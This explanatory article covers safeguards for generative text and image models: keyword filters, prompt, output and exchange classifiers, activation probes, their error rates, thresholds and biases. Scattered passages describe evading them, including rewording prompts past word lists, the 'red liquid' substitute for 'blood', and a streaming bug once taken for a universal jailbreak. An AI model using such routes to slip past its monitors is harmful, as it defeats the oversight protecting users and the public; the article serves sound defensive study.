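# Keyword filters, output classifiers and internal-feature monitors for generative model safety

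## The three kinds of safeguard and how their errors are counted

Generative models are neural networks that produce text or images from a written request, called a prompt. Companies that offer them to the public have to block some outputs, such as instructions for chemical weapons, working cyberattacks, pornography, gore, and pictures of someone else's cartoon characters. The checks that do this are called safeguards or guardrails, and most of them belong to one of three kinds. A keyword filter blocks or flags a prompt that contains a listed word or pattern. A classifier is a separate trained model that scores material for harm. A prompt classifier scores the request before the generator produces anything, and an output classifier scores the resulting text or image. An internal-feature monitor reads numbers from inside the generator while it runs.

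What each of these has to go on depends on where it sits, which is easiest to understand by following a request through.

### A request to a language model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A keyword filter can act as soon as the prompt arrives, but it only checks the text for listed words. A prompt classifier can act at the same point and uses the whole prompt, so it can detect a request that contains no listed word. Neither receives any evidence of how the model would answer.

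The software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the model's layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a response of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

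An internal-feature monitor on a language model is usually an activation probe, a small classifier, often linear, trained on the model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag harmful prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) ran a probe throughout the response as well as on the prompt. A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. However, each probe is tied to one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

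Most chatbots stream their answers, so an output classifier has to judge a response before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to estimate at every token whether the complete response would be harmful. The system cuts off the response once the estimate passes a set level, but any text already shown to the user stays on the screen. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, and one tester's report appeared to show a general way to defeat the system until the researchers found the bug.

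Some harmful responses make sense only alongside the prompt, so an output classifier that receives only the response can miss them. An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt and response together. Cunningham and colleagues moved to this design in 2026.

Providers combine these checks. In GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which OpenAI described in July 2026, a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses the output stream while a separate check tests whether the content is harmful. The stream then resumes or ends. Fast classifiers also flag conversations that involve biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines only those. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

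### A request to an image model

Now suppose the request is for a picture of a mutilated body in a street, and the generator is a diffusion model, the usual design for images. A keyword filter and a prompt classifier can act on the prompt as before. The prompt then goes to the text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers. *SafeGuider* (2025) explains that the encoder marks the beginning and end of the prompt, pads it to a fixed length and produces a matrix of embeddings. Many image models use the language encoder CLIP, which *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives as its example.

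Generation starts with a latent, a compressed numerical form of the picture, which at first is random noise. At each denoising step, a network uses the current latent and the embeddings to predict how to change the latent so that it looks less like noise and more like a picture that fits the prompt. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels.

A half-finished latent looks like static to a person, but software can get more out of it. Many recent models treat the noise x₀ and the finished latent x₁ as the two ends of a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1 along it:

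xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. Rearranging gives an estimate of the finished latent from any point on the way:

x₁ ≈ xₜ + (1 − t)·v

The estimate takes almost no extra compute, since the network has already computed v. In *InGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba decoded the estimate at each of nine steps for a sample picture. Recognisable scene content appeared by the third or fourth step, when the latent still looked noisy. An internal-feature monitor on an image model can therefore read the embeddings before denoising and the half-finished image during it.

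An output classifier examines the finished picture, which is the best evidence of what the user would receive, but by then the provider has already run every denoising step. The classifier can check the whole picture before any of it reaches the user, which is harder to do with text.

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most image safeguards act before or after generation and leave the denoising unguarded. The layers described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* fit that description. A language model screens the request, then a second model checks the text and any uploaded images before they reach the generator, and checks the finished picture before anyone sees it.

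### Refusals trained into the model

Developers can also train the chatbot itself to refuse the nerve-agent question. The refusal comes from the same computation as any other answer, so there is no separate score to log or threshold to adjust, and moving the boundary usually requires more training. GPT-6 Astra is an exception. According to its system card, the model was also trained with a second, stricter boundary that OpenAI can switch on for riskier accounts.

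Trained refusals are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Kramár and colleagues say they use monitoring because current training does not make refusals robust enough. On a set of jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues held back from training, their model alone refused 14%, while the system with classifiers on prompts and outputs refused over 95%. Training has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests and Astra refused 91.5%. Those tests and Sharma's cover different subjects and use different attacks, so the 91.5% and 95% figures should not be compared. Still, a model that fails to refuse 8.5% of such requests gives an attacker who can keep trying many chances to succeed.

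Providers worry most about the universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. According to Sharma and colleagues, a trick that works only once is of little use to an untrained person who wants to build a weapon, because that person needs correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row and cannot check them.

A second layer helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If the trained refusal and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get past both. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

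Outside safeguards can also vary by customer while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A flag also does not have to lead to a refusal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 could use a fallback, handing a flagged prompt to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

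For image models, the closest equivalent to a trained refusal is concept erasure, which changes the model's weights or sampling so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity or blood. The model still generates an image from the prompt, ideally without that concept.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier or a probe gives each item a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely harmful. The provider chooses a threshold τ, and the safeguard flags item x whenever score(x) > τ. A keyword filter produces only a match or no match, so the only way to make it stricter is to change the list. A language model prompted to give a yes-or-no verdict similarly has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues could adjust the threshold for their probes but not for the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

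Whatever the threshold, a safeguard can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- false positive rate (FPR) = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- false negative rate (FNR) = harmful items missed ÷ all harmful items

Some sources report recall, which is 1 − FNR. Computing any of these requires someone to have sorted the items into harmful and harmless beforehand. Nobody has done that for live traffic, so providers tend to report the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a safeguard flags, rightly or wrongly. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

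flag rate = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

When π is much smaller than the false positive rate, the flag rate is nearly equal to the false positive rate, and most flagged requests are harmless.

A cascade's flag rate depends on which stage is counted. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their final system, which is the share of queries the whole cascade would have refused in a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, a probe, flagged about 5.5% of traffic and passed it on.

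The table shows what moving a threshold does. It uses 100,000 invented requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and two imaginary classifiers.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmless flagged (of 99,000) | Harmful missed (of 1,000) | FPR | FNR | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.3 | 4,950 | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5.90% |
| A at 0.6 | 990 | 200 | 1% | 20% | 1.79% |
| A at 0.9 | 99 | 450 | 0.1% | 45% | 0.65% |
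| B at 0.5 | 990 | 120 | 1% | 12% | 1.87% |

Raising A's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 stops it from flagging 4,851 harmless requests and lets 400 more harmful ones through, without making A itself any better or worse. If A's maker sets its threshold at 0.3 and B's maker sets B's at 0.5, they can advertise that A catches 95% of harmful requests and B catches 88%. But when both have a false positive rate of 1%, B catches 88% and A only 80%. Matching the thresholds wouldn't make the comparison fair, because 0.5 on one classifier's scale has no fixed relation to 0.5 on another's. Two safeguards can be compared only at the same false positive rate or, if the traffic is unlabelled, at the same flag rate.

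To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get past it. Published figures often omit the false positive rate. For example, OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult examples, but doesn't give the rate alongside them. Recall is hard to interpret without it, because a monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

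Trained refusals make the same two errors, although they have no adjustable threshold. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's score for not refusing harmless biology requests rose from 0.917 to 0.989, while its score for safe answers to the most severe requests fell from 0.958 to 0.943. With Astra, the first score fell to 0.978 and the second rose to 0.998. The 0.055 gain in safe answers came with a loss of only 0.011 on harmless requests, so better training can improve the tradeoff between the two errors as well as shift the balance between them.

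A false positive rate also depends on which harmless items are tested. Hard negatives are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified cyberattack prompts using the same instructions throughout, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.09% of short hard negatives. Two safeguards with the same false positive rate on everyday traffic can therefore still differ on hard negatives, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

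Whoever sets a detector's threshold has to decide how much each kind of error counts. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. A company whose customers are security researchers might well disagree, and different weights would change its thresholds and could change how it ranks the same detectors.

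The last measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that end with harmful content reaching the attacker. It differs from the false negative rate of any one safeguard because it depends on everything between the attacker and the content, including the generator's own behaviour. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers, with prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures. Of these prompts, 77.0% led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen, so the attack success rate was 1.09%. If every blocked request would otherwise have yielded a forbidden picture, the safeguards missed nearly 5% of the forbidden pictures (1.09 out of 22.99).

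The rate also depends on how answers are graded. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people tried to break the system by hand, and an answer counted as harmful only if it earned at least half as many marks for detail as an unguarded model's answer. A vaguer answer that got past the safeguards counted as a success for the defence.

### What is in dispute

People who build these systems agree on most of the above, but they disagree about rewording, false alarms and how useful the generator's internal states are.

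A keyword filter matches exact words, so rewording a request can evade it. Trained classifiers and probes should respond to meaning, but they learned it from examples, and an attacker can write prompts unlike any of them. Tests are needed to measure how much protection remains when the same harmful request is made in another form, and the results could differ for text and images.

The harm from false alarms is harder to assess because it depends on who is affected. OpenAI expects Astra's checks to stop some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million requests, which a provider might consider negligible even if a researcher who is refused repeatedly finds the product unusable.

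Almost everyone agrees that probes, which read a model's internal states, need little compute. The stronger claim is that activations and half-finished images contain information that a separate classifier can't get from the text or final image alone. *InGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, relies on a version of this claim. It attributes the limits of outside classifiers to their lack of access to the model's own representations. The opposing view is that a probe detects the same things as a classifier but with less compute. The way to decide between these views is to test whether adding a probe to a good classifier catches more harm at the same false positive rate.

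## Matching words in the prompt

A keyword filter needs only a list, with no training, and its mistakes are easy to trace because every match comes from a particular entry.

### How the filter runs

The program first normalises the prompt by removing differences that don't matter to a reader. It usually changes capitals to lower case, reduces repeated spaces to one and converts variant forms of a character to a standard form. Without this step, an entry for "blood" would not match "Blood" at the start of a sentence.

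Next, the program splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks, so "A shirt soaked in blood." becomes a, shirt, soaked, in, blood. If the list includes phrases, such as "ski mask", the program also has to check short runs of neighbouring words.

In whole-word matching, the program then looks up each word of the prompt in the list. With a data structure such as a hash table, this takes about as long for 20,000 entries as for 20. Substring matching searches for each entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, so "blood" also matches "bloodstained". Operators who want something in between can write a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `\bblood(y|ied|stained)?\b`, in which `\b` marks the edge of a word, matches "blood", "bloody", "bloodied" and "bloodstained" but not "bloodhound". Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes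 custom lists in which each rule is either an exact match or a regular expression.

Finally, the program acts on any match. It can block the prompt, so that the generator never runs, or flag it, which lets the prompt through but records the match. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, the documentation for a tool that checks traffic to AI models, suggests that new rules only flag prompts at first, so that the operator can check the logs for false positives before starting to block.

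The third option is to rewrite the prompt. A keyword filter on its own can only delete a listed term or swap in a fixed replacement. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a more elaborate version, in which ChatGPT rewrote each request before passing it to the image generator, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.

### The case for a list

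A keyword filter uses almost no compute, since it needs no neural network. Like a prompt classifier, it also saves the compute needed to generate a picture that the provider would then throw away.

Anyone can read a keyword filter's rules, even without knowing anything about machine learning. When a term matches, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service returns the term and the name of the list that contains it. In Microsoft's example, the entry "bleed" matches a threat to beat someone until they bleed. An operator who thinks a block was wrong can find and delete the entry responsible, which isn't possible when a classifier gives a harmless prompt a high score.

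Lists are also quick to change, because the provider only has to type in the new term. According to Microsoft, a new term usually takes effect within five minutes, and a customer can have up to 10,000 terms across all lists. Changing what a trained classifier blocks can take much longer. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a provider that wants to block a new US president's name after an election and would have to retrain an ordinary classifier to do so.

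### Names are easier to list than acts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, published the sizes of their word lists and a sample of the entries. Their benchmark has 6,432 prompts for forbidden pictures, in 14 categories. To build the lists, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out representative keywords from each prompt. For eleven categories they kept roughly the 20 most frequent keywords. For logos, political figures and cartoon characters they kept every distinct name.

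| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | 440 | Toyota logo, Apple logo |
| Political figures | 202 | Angela Merkel, Abraham Lincoln |
| Cartoon characters | 198 | Tinker Bell, Piglet, Alice |
| Other illegal content | 34 | forger, poacher, counterfeit |
| Political metaphor | 27 | satire, caricature, power |
| Explicit pornography | 21 | nude, explicit, exposed |
| Each of the other eight | 20 | gun, blood, syringe, cash |

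Names make up 840 of the 1,082 entries, partly because of the method. The method is reasonable because someone who wants a picture of Piglet will usually write "Piglet". Each name needs its own entry, but that entry covers most requests for the character, and a patient person can complete the list by working through a catalogue of characters.

A prompt can describe a robbery without using the word, for example as a masked man at a shop counter. The theft list therefore includes things that often appear near a robbery, such as "crowbar", "ski mask", "cash", "store" and "register". The list for drug crimes includes "smoke", "wrappers" and "dimly lit alley", and the one for illegal trade includes "bag" and "money". A prompt for a picture of a woman paying cash at a grocery store would match the theft list twice, on "cash" and "store".

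The lists include these everyday words because Zhang and colleagues counted how often a word appeared in risky prompts but didn't check how often it appears in harmless ones. The benchmark contains only risky prompts, so it can't be used to measure how many ordinary requests the lists would stop. The lists caught 92.9% of the benchmark prompts, but this is weak evidence of how well they would catch prompts written by other people, because their entries came from the benchmark itself.

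Prompts for some acts seem to be detectable from very few words. A single keyword was enough to detect about 90% of the prompts for bloody content and drug crimes. However, GPT-4o had polished most of the prompts, with instructions to emphasise each prompt's category, so the name of the act probably appears more often than it would in prompts from real users.

A commercial service's list of names has to cover every character under copyright, including new ones, whereas the benchmark started with a fixed set of 200 companies and about 200 Disney and Pokémon characters. Some names are also ordinary words or belong to ordinary people. The entry "Apple logo" avoids blocking fruit by adding a second word, but the cartoon list contains plain "Alice", "Anna" and "Edgar", which would block a request for a birthday card for anyone called Anna. Matching names also fails when the picture shows someone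 the prompt didn't name. In a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the model occasionally produced public figures who hadn't been requested by name.

### A short list worked by hand

Suppose an operator who wants to block only gore takes five entries from Zhang and colleagues' lists: blood, gun, joint, pill and pus. The next table applies them to seven invented prompts, first with whole-word matching and then with substring matching.

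| Prompt | Gore? | Whole words | Substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man lying in a pool of blood | Yes | Blocks (blood) | Blocks (blood) |
| A bloodstained shirt on a corpse | Yes | Misses | Blocks (blood) |
| A dead man with his throat cut | Yes | Misses | Misses |
| A roast joint with potatoes | No | Blocks (joint) | Blocks (joint) |
| A poster for a blood donation drive | No | Blocks (blood) | Blocks (blood) |
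| An octopus on a coral reef | No | Allows | Blocks (pus) |
| A cat asleep on a pillow | No | Allows | Blocks (pill) |

Whole-word matching catches one of the three gory prompts and blocks two of the four harmless ones. Substring matching catches one more gory prompt and blocks all four harmless ones. (Real error rates would be very different, since these prompts were chosen to produce errors.)

The roast prompt is a false alarm because "joint" has two senses. The blood donation poster uses "blood" in its usual sense but has nothing to do with violence. The filter can't distinguish these cases from the ones it is meant to catch because it doesn't use the neighbouring words.

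The false alarm on "octopus" is an instance of the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter matches letters inside a harmless word. The name comes from April 1996, when AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words prevents these false alarms, but the filter then misses "bloodstained" unless someone adds that word or writes a pattern for it.

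The filter misses the cut throat because of ordinary paraphrase, and the user may not have been trying to evade it. The operator could add "throat" to the filter, but that would also block a prompt about a doctor examining a patient's throat. Adding "throat cut" instead would block fewer harmless prompts but miss "slit throat".

Keyword lists seem to have expanded to cover a substitute for "blood". OpenAI's 2023 card says people could use the harmless phrase "red liquid" instead with early versions of DALL·E 3, and cites this as a reason for several layers of protection. Two years later, "red liquid" is one of the 20 entries on Zhang and colleagues' list for bloody content. A filter with that entry would block a chemistry student's request for a picture of a flask of red liquid.

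### Whose words the lists remove

Word filters raise false alarms more often for some people than for others. Some of the best evidence comes from the word lists developers used to filter web text before training a language model on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited one such collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Its makers had removed every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

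Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the excluded documents and grouped them by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also compared documents mentioning different identities and found that the list was most likely to exclude those mentioning sexual orientations. In a sample they read by hand, 22% of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

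They also used a model to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The model learned dialects from tweets, so it may have mislabelled some web pages, and the removal rates don't measure how many of the removed documents were harmless. Even so, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seven to one. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all to build web datasets.

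These percentages don't apply to prompts, because a long document has many more chances to match. If one word in 10,000 matches by accident, and each match is independent, a 500-word page has a 4.9% chance of being filtered out, while a 20-word prompt has a 0.2% chance of being blocked. But the cause of the imbalance also applies to prompts. A word that is usually offensive in one community's writing may be ordinary in another's, and a keyword list filters both uses the same way.

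In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the C4 word list to newer web pages, removing single sentences instead of whole documents. They searched for sentences that mention real people and looked up each person's gender and origin. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Some of this reflects what the sentences were about, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Some of it is probably error, since one of the list's most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's first name. A second list, meant to catch hate speech, had "married to" among its five most frequent matches.

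Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested three toxicity classifiers, and each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. But two of them removed mentions less evenly across groups than the C4 list did. One removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, a ratio of three to one, while the list's ratio was below two to one. Replacing a list with a classifier can therefore reduce removals without making them fairer.

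### Learning what the list can't say

A text classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using a word list. Image-safety researchers often test one called NSFW-T, which michellejieli (2022) released as *NSFW_text_classifier* ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work"). Its representation of each token in a prompt depends on the other tokens, so it can in principle interpret "joint" differently beside "roast" than beside "smoking". It outputs a probability that the text is NSFW, and researchers commonly flag anything above 0.5.

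Published accounts differ on which model NSFW-T is built on. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier built on CLIP, the text encoder inside many image generators. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), an audit that found that NSFW-T over-flags harmless prompts in some dialects, describes it as DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model. The model card by michellejieli has DistilRoBERTa in its title and DistilBERT in its text. The configuration file of a derived model, circulus's *nsfw_text*, lists DistilBERT, with six layers and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. RoBERTa models have a vocabulary of about 50,000, so DistilBERT is almost certainly right. NSFW-T is therefore a separate prompt classifier that works with any generator, whereas a detector built on the generator's own encoder would be an internal-feature monitor.

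According to the model card, the classifier was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts labelled for whether they were "inappropriate and unprofessional". The card's example of NSFW text is a sarcastic remark about someone humiliating themselves in public, which the classifier scores at 0.999. That score is reasonable for office chat, but the remark doesn't describe a picture, and training on posts like it wouldn't enable a classifier to flag Piglet as a copyrighted character.

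Liu and colleagues' Latent Guard keeps the list but checks whether a prompt contains a listed concept, such as "murder", in any wording. It does this with the image model's own text encoder, so it is an internal-feature monitor that uses a list of concepts.

The encoder turns both the concept and the prompt into embeddings, one for each token. A small trained layer then compares them using attention, a way of weighting some tokens more than others:

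A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

h = A·V

Here Q comes from the concept's tokens, K and V come from the prompt's tokens, and d is the length of the vectors. Each row of A contains the weights given to the words of the prompt when looking for this concept. For "murder" and "a man gets murdered", nearly all the weight should go to "murdered". The result h summarizes the prompt in relation to that concept. The system compares h with a similar summary of the concept itself and blocks the prompt if the two are close enough for any concept on the list.

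The layer has to learn which summaries should be close. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then write a harmless twin of each prompt, changing as little as possible, such as "a man gets kissed" for "a man gets murdered". Training pulls each concept towards its harmful prompt and pushes it away from the twin and from prompts about other concepts. Without the twins, the system became much worse at recognising synonyms.

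Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts adds about a millisecond, because the encoder has to process the prompt anyway and the system can store the concepts' embeddings in advance. The 7-billion-parameter language model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison took 383 milliseconds.

An operator can add concepts to Latent Guard's list or remove them without retraining. To check that the list drives the decisions, Liu and colleagues removed half of it, and accuracy on a public set of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%. Latent Guard is therefore as flexible as a keyword list, but it still depends on someone thinking of every concept. It is also less transparent than a keyword list, because an operator can find out which concept matched but can't check by eye why a prompt counted as close to it.

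### Lists beside classifiers

Image services reveal little about their word lists, though Liu and colleagues report that two commercial image generators, Midjourney and Leonardo.ai, appear to use them. OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 gives more detail. The model had word lists for various categories, which OpenAI based on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and results from early users. After a trial in which about 3,500 images contained public figures, the company added a longer list for specific people, along with refusals by ChatGPT and a classifier for finished images. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that lists, prompt rewriting and the output classifier together cut images of public figures to zero in a test with 500 synthetic prompts, but this result doesn't show how much the lists contributed.

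According to OpenAI, models screen requests to the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5. Microsoft still offers both classifiers and term lists, and says the classifiers are sufficient for most moderation, with the lists for terms that matter to a particular customer. The customer can have the service skip the classifiers when a term matches or run them regardless.

That division of labour suits each method's strengths. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, NSFW-T did little to stop logos and cartoon characters, while the word list stopped nearly all of them. The list had an advantage because it was drawn from the test prompts, but a provider that has promised a studio to block 50 named characters is in much the same position, since it knows the names in advance and can add them the same day.

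## Judging the output with a separate classifier

A word list or prompt classifier has to predict from the request what the generator will produce, and it is often wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which 3,112 prompts written to elicit forbidden pictures produced only 685 of them. A detector that blocked all of those prompts would also have blocked 2,427 pictures that broke no rule. Some providers might accept that, given the intent behind the prompts. But a prompt that seems acceptable can also produce a forbidden picture, as when DALL·E 3 drew public figures whom nobody had named, and no check on the prompt can catch that error.

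People who favour output classifiers argue that a safeguard should examine what reaches the user, because that is where the harm lies. They also argue that because the classifier is a separate model, a developer who finds a gap can retrain it without changing the generator. Retraining the generator could change how it handles unrelated requests, and the developer would have to test it again.

A separate classifier can also keep working after the generator it was built for is replaced. In 2025 OpenAI moved from DALL·E, a diffusion model, to image generation in GPT-4o, an autoregressive model that produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. A detector that relied on DALL·E's intermediate latents would have been useless after the change. A classifier that takes only the finished picture as input doesn't depend on how the picture was generated, and OpenAI (2025)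 could build on its existing safety infrastructure.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

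A classifier needs many labelled examples on both sides of that boundary to learn it. Real examples are scarce because few users ask for nerve agents, and their requests don't come with labels. Sharma and colleagues, who built the first version, therefore had a language model write the examples. They gave the model a rule from the constitution, and it wrote prompts that fell under the rule and responses to those prompts. They then had the examples translated and rewritten in many styles, including those of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would not depend on one way of asking. Each example took its label from the rule behind it, so people didn't have to label them one by one. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned language models on these examples, which means they trained existing models further on this narrower task.

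The rules about what is allowed matter as much as the prohibitions. If the training data contained only weapons questions and small talk, a classifier could get nearly everything right by flagging any mention of chemistry. Including harmless chemistry questions, such as homework on reaction rates, penalises that shortcut. The developer can generate more of these hard negatives wherever false alarms turn up. When the policy changes, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

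One weakness is that the classifier learns from text that no user wrote. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve it, as could synthetic examples aimed at the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden content. Another weakness is that the classifier gets no training examples of harms its rules leave out. A constitution that covers only weapons doesn't protect someone whose former partner wants help with a harassment campaign. Anthropic would need different rules and another round of training to cover harassment.

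The first version had a prompt classifier, which Anthropic calls an input classifier, and an output classifier that updated its estimate at every token and could stop a response midway. Scoring an unfinished response is harder than scoring a complete one, because a response that begins as a history lesson can end as a harmful recipe. Stopping a response early limits how much harmful text gets out, but the classifier has less evidence to go on and is more likely to cut off a real history lesson.

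In early 2025, this protection added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues write that these increases made the system less practical to deploy.

### Scoring the response together with the prompt

An answer such as "yes, for about two hours" could be about bread or a bomb, depending on the question.

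In the first version, the output classifier did not receive the prompt, and the prompt classifier had to decide before the model responded. The meaning of a request can become clear only once the model starts to answer. Neither classifier had the whole conversation, and testers found ways to get harmful material past both.

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, so it can still stop a request before the model answers. As the response arrives, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of all the preceding text. A language model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the classifier only needs to process the new tokens in each batch, not the whole prompt again.

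The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of model they already used as a prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the response as well as the prompt. They could have kept an output-only classifier as an extra layer, but chose the simpler design. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities in this design less than half as often as in the old design.

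The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old safeguards, because a model the size of Haiku now scored everything, while the old design had used a smaller model to score the responses. If the old design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%. That is a lot of compute to use on every conversation to catch a very rare kind. The final system adds only about 1%, because an activation probe screens the traffic first and passes few conversations on.

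Refusals also fell, though by less than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the old two-classifier design for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. A different threshold, newer training data or different traffic could each explain why the rebuilt version refused less than the 2025 original.

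The exchange classifier alone refused even less, 0.038%. Both designs refused the same 0.1% of WildChat, so a looser threshold alone does not explain the fall from 0.073% to 0.038%. In this comparison, giving the classifier both sides of the conversation reduced both kinds of error but required more compute.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Anthropic's classifiers protect Anthropic's own services. A developer who can't build such a system can use an open-weight guard model, which is a language model trained for moderation, with weights that anyone can download. One example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

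Qwen3Guard can classify a prompt alone or a prompt together with its response. It outputs a short text with a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category such as violence, sexual content or self-harm. For a response, the text also records whether the chatbot refused. A second version labels each token as it arrives, for services that stream their answers.

The "controversial" label partly substitutes for an adjustable threshold. The developer of a children's homework app can treat controversial material as unsafe, and the developer of a tool for novelists can allow it. Developers have only these two settings unless they do the extra work of extracting the probabilities behind the labels, whereas Anthropic can set its threshold anywhere.

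The two designs also differ in breadth. Qwen3Guard's categories cover much of what people might ask a general chatbot, while Anthropic's constitution covered a few kinds of weapon, with examples of both permitted and prohibited content. A guard model that learned violence as one broad category has probably had much less training in distinguishing a chemistry student's question from one asked by someone planning a poisoning.

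A classifier with fixed categories commits the developer to its maker's idea of what is harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, an older family of guard models, partly avoids this by taking the list of categories in its prompt. The developer can delete or reword a category without retraining, though the model is likely to be less reliable on categories that were not in its training data.

### Checking a finished picture

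The best-known image checker came with the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion in a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis worked through the checker's code after a picture of dolphins came back as a black square.

The checker relies on CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for pictures. The two were trained together on captioned pictures, so a picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. A program can therefore measure how well a picture matches a phrase without further training.

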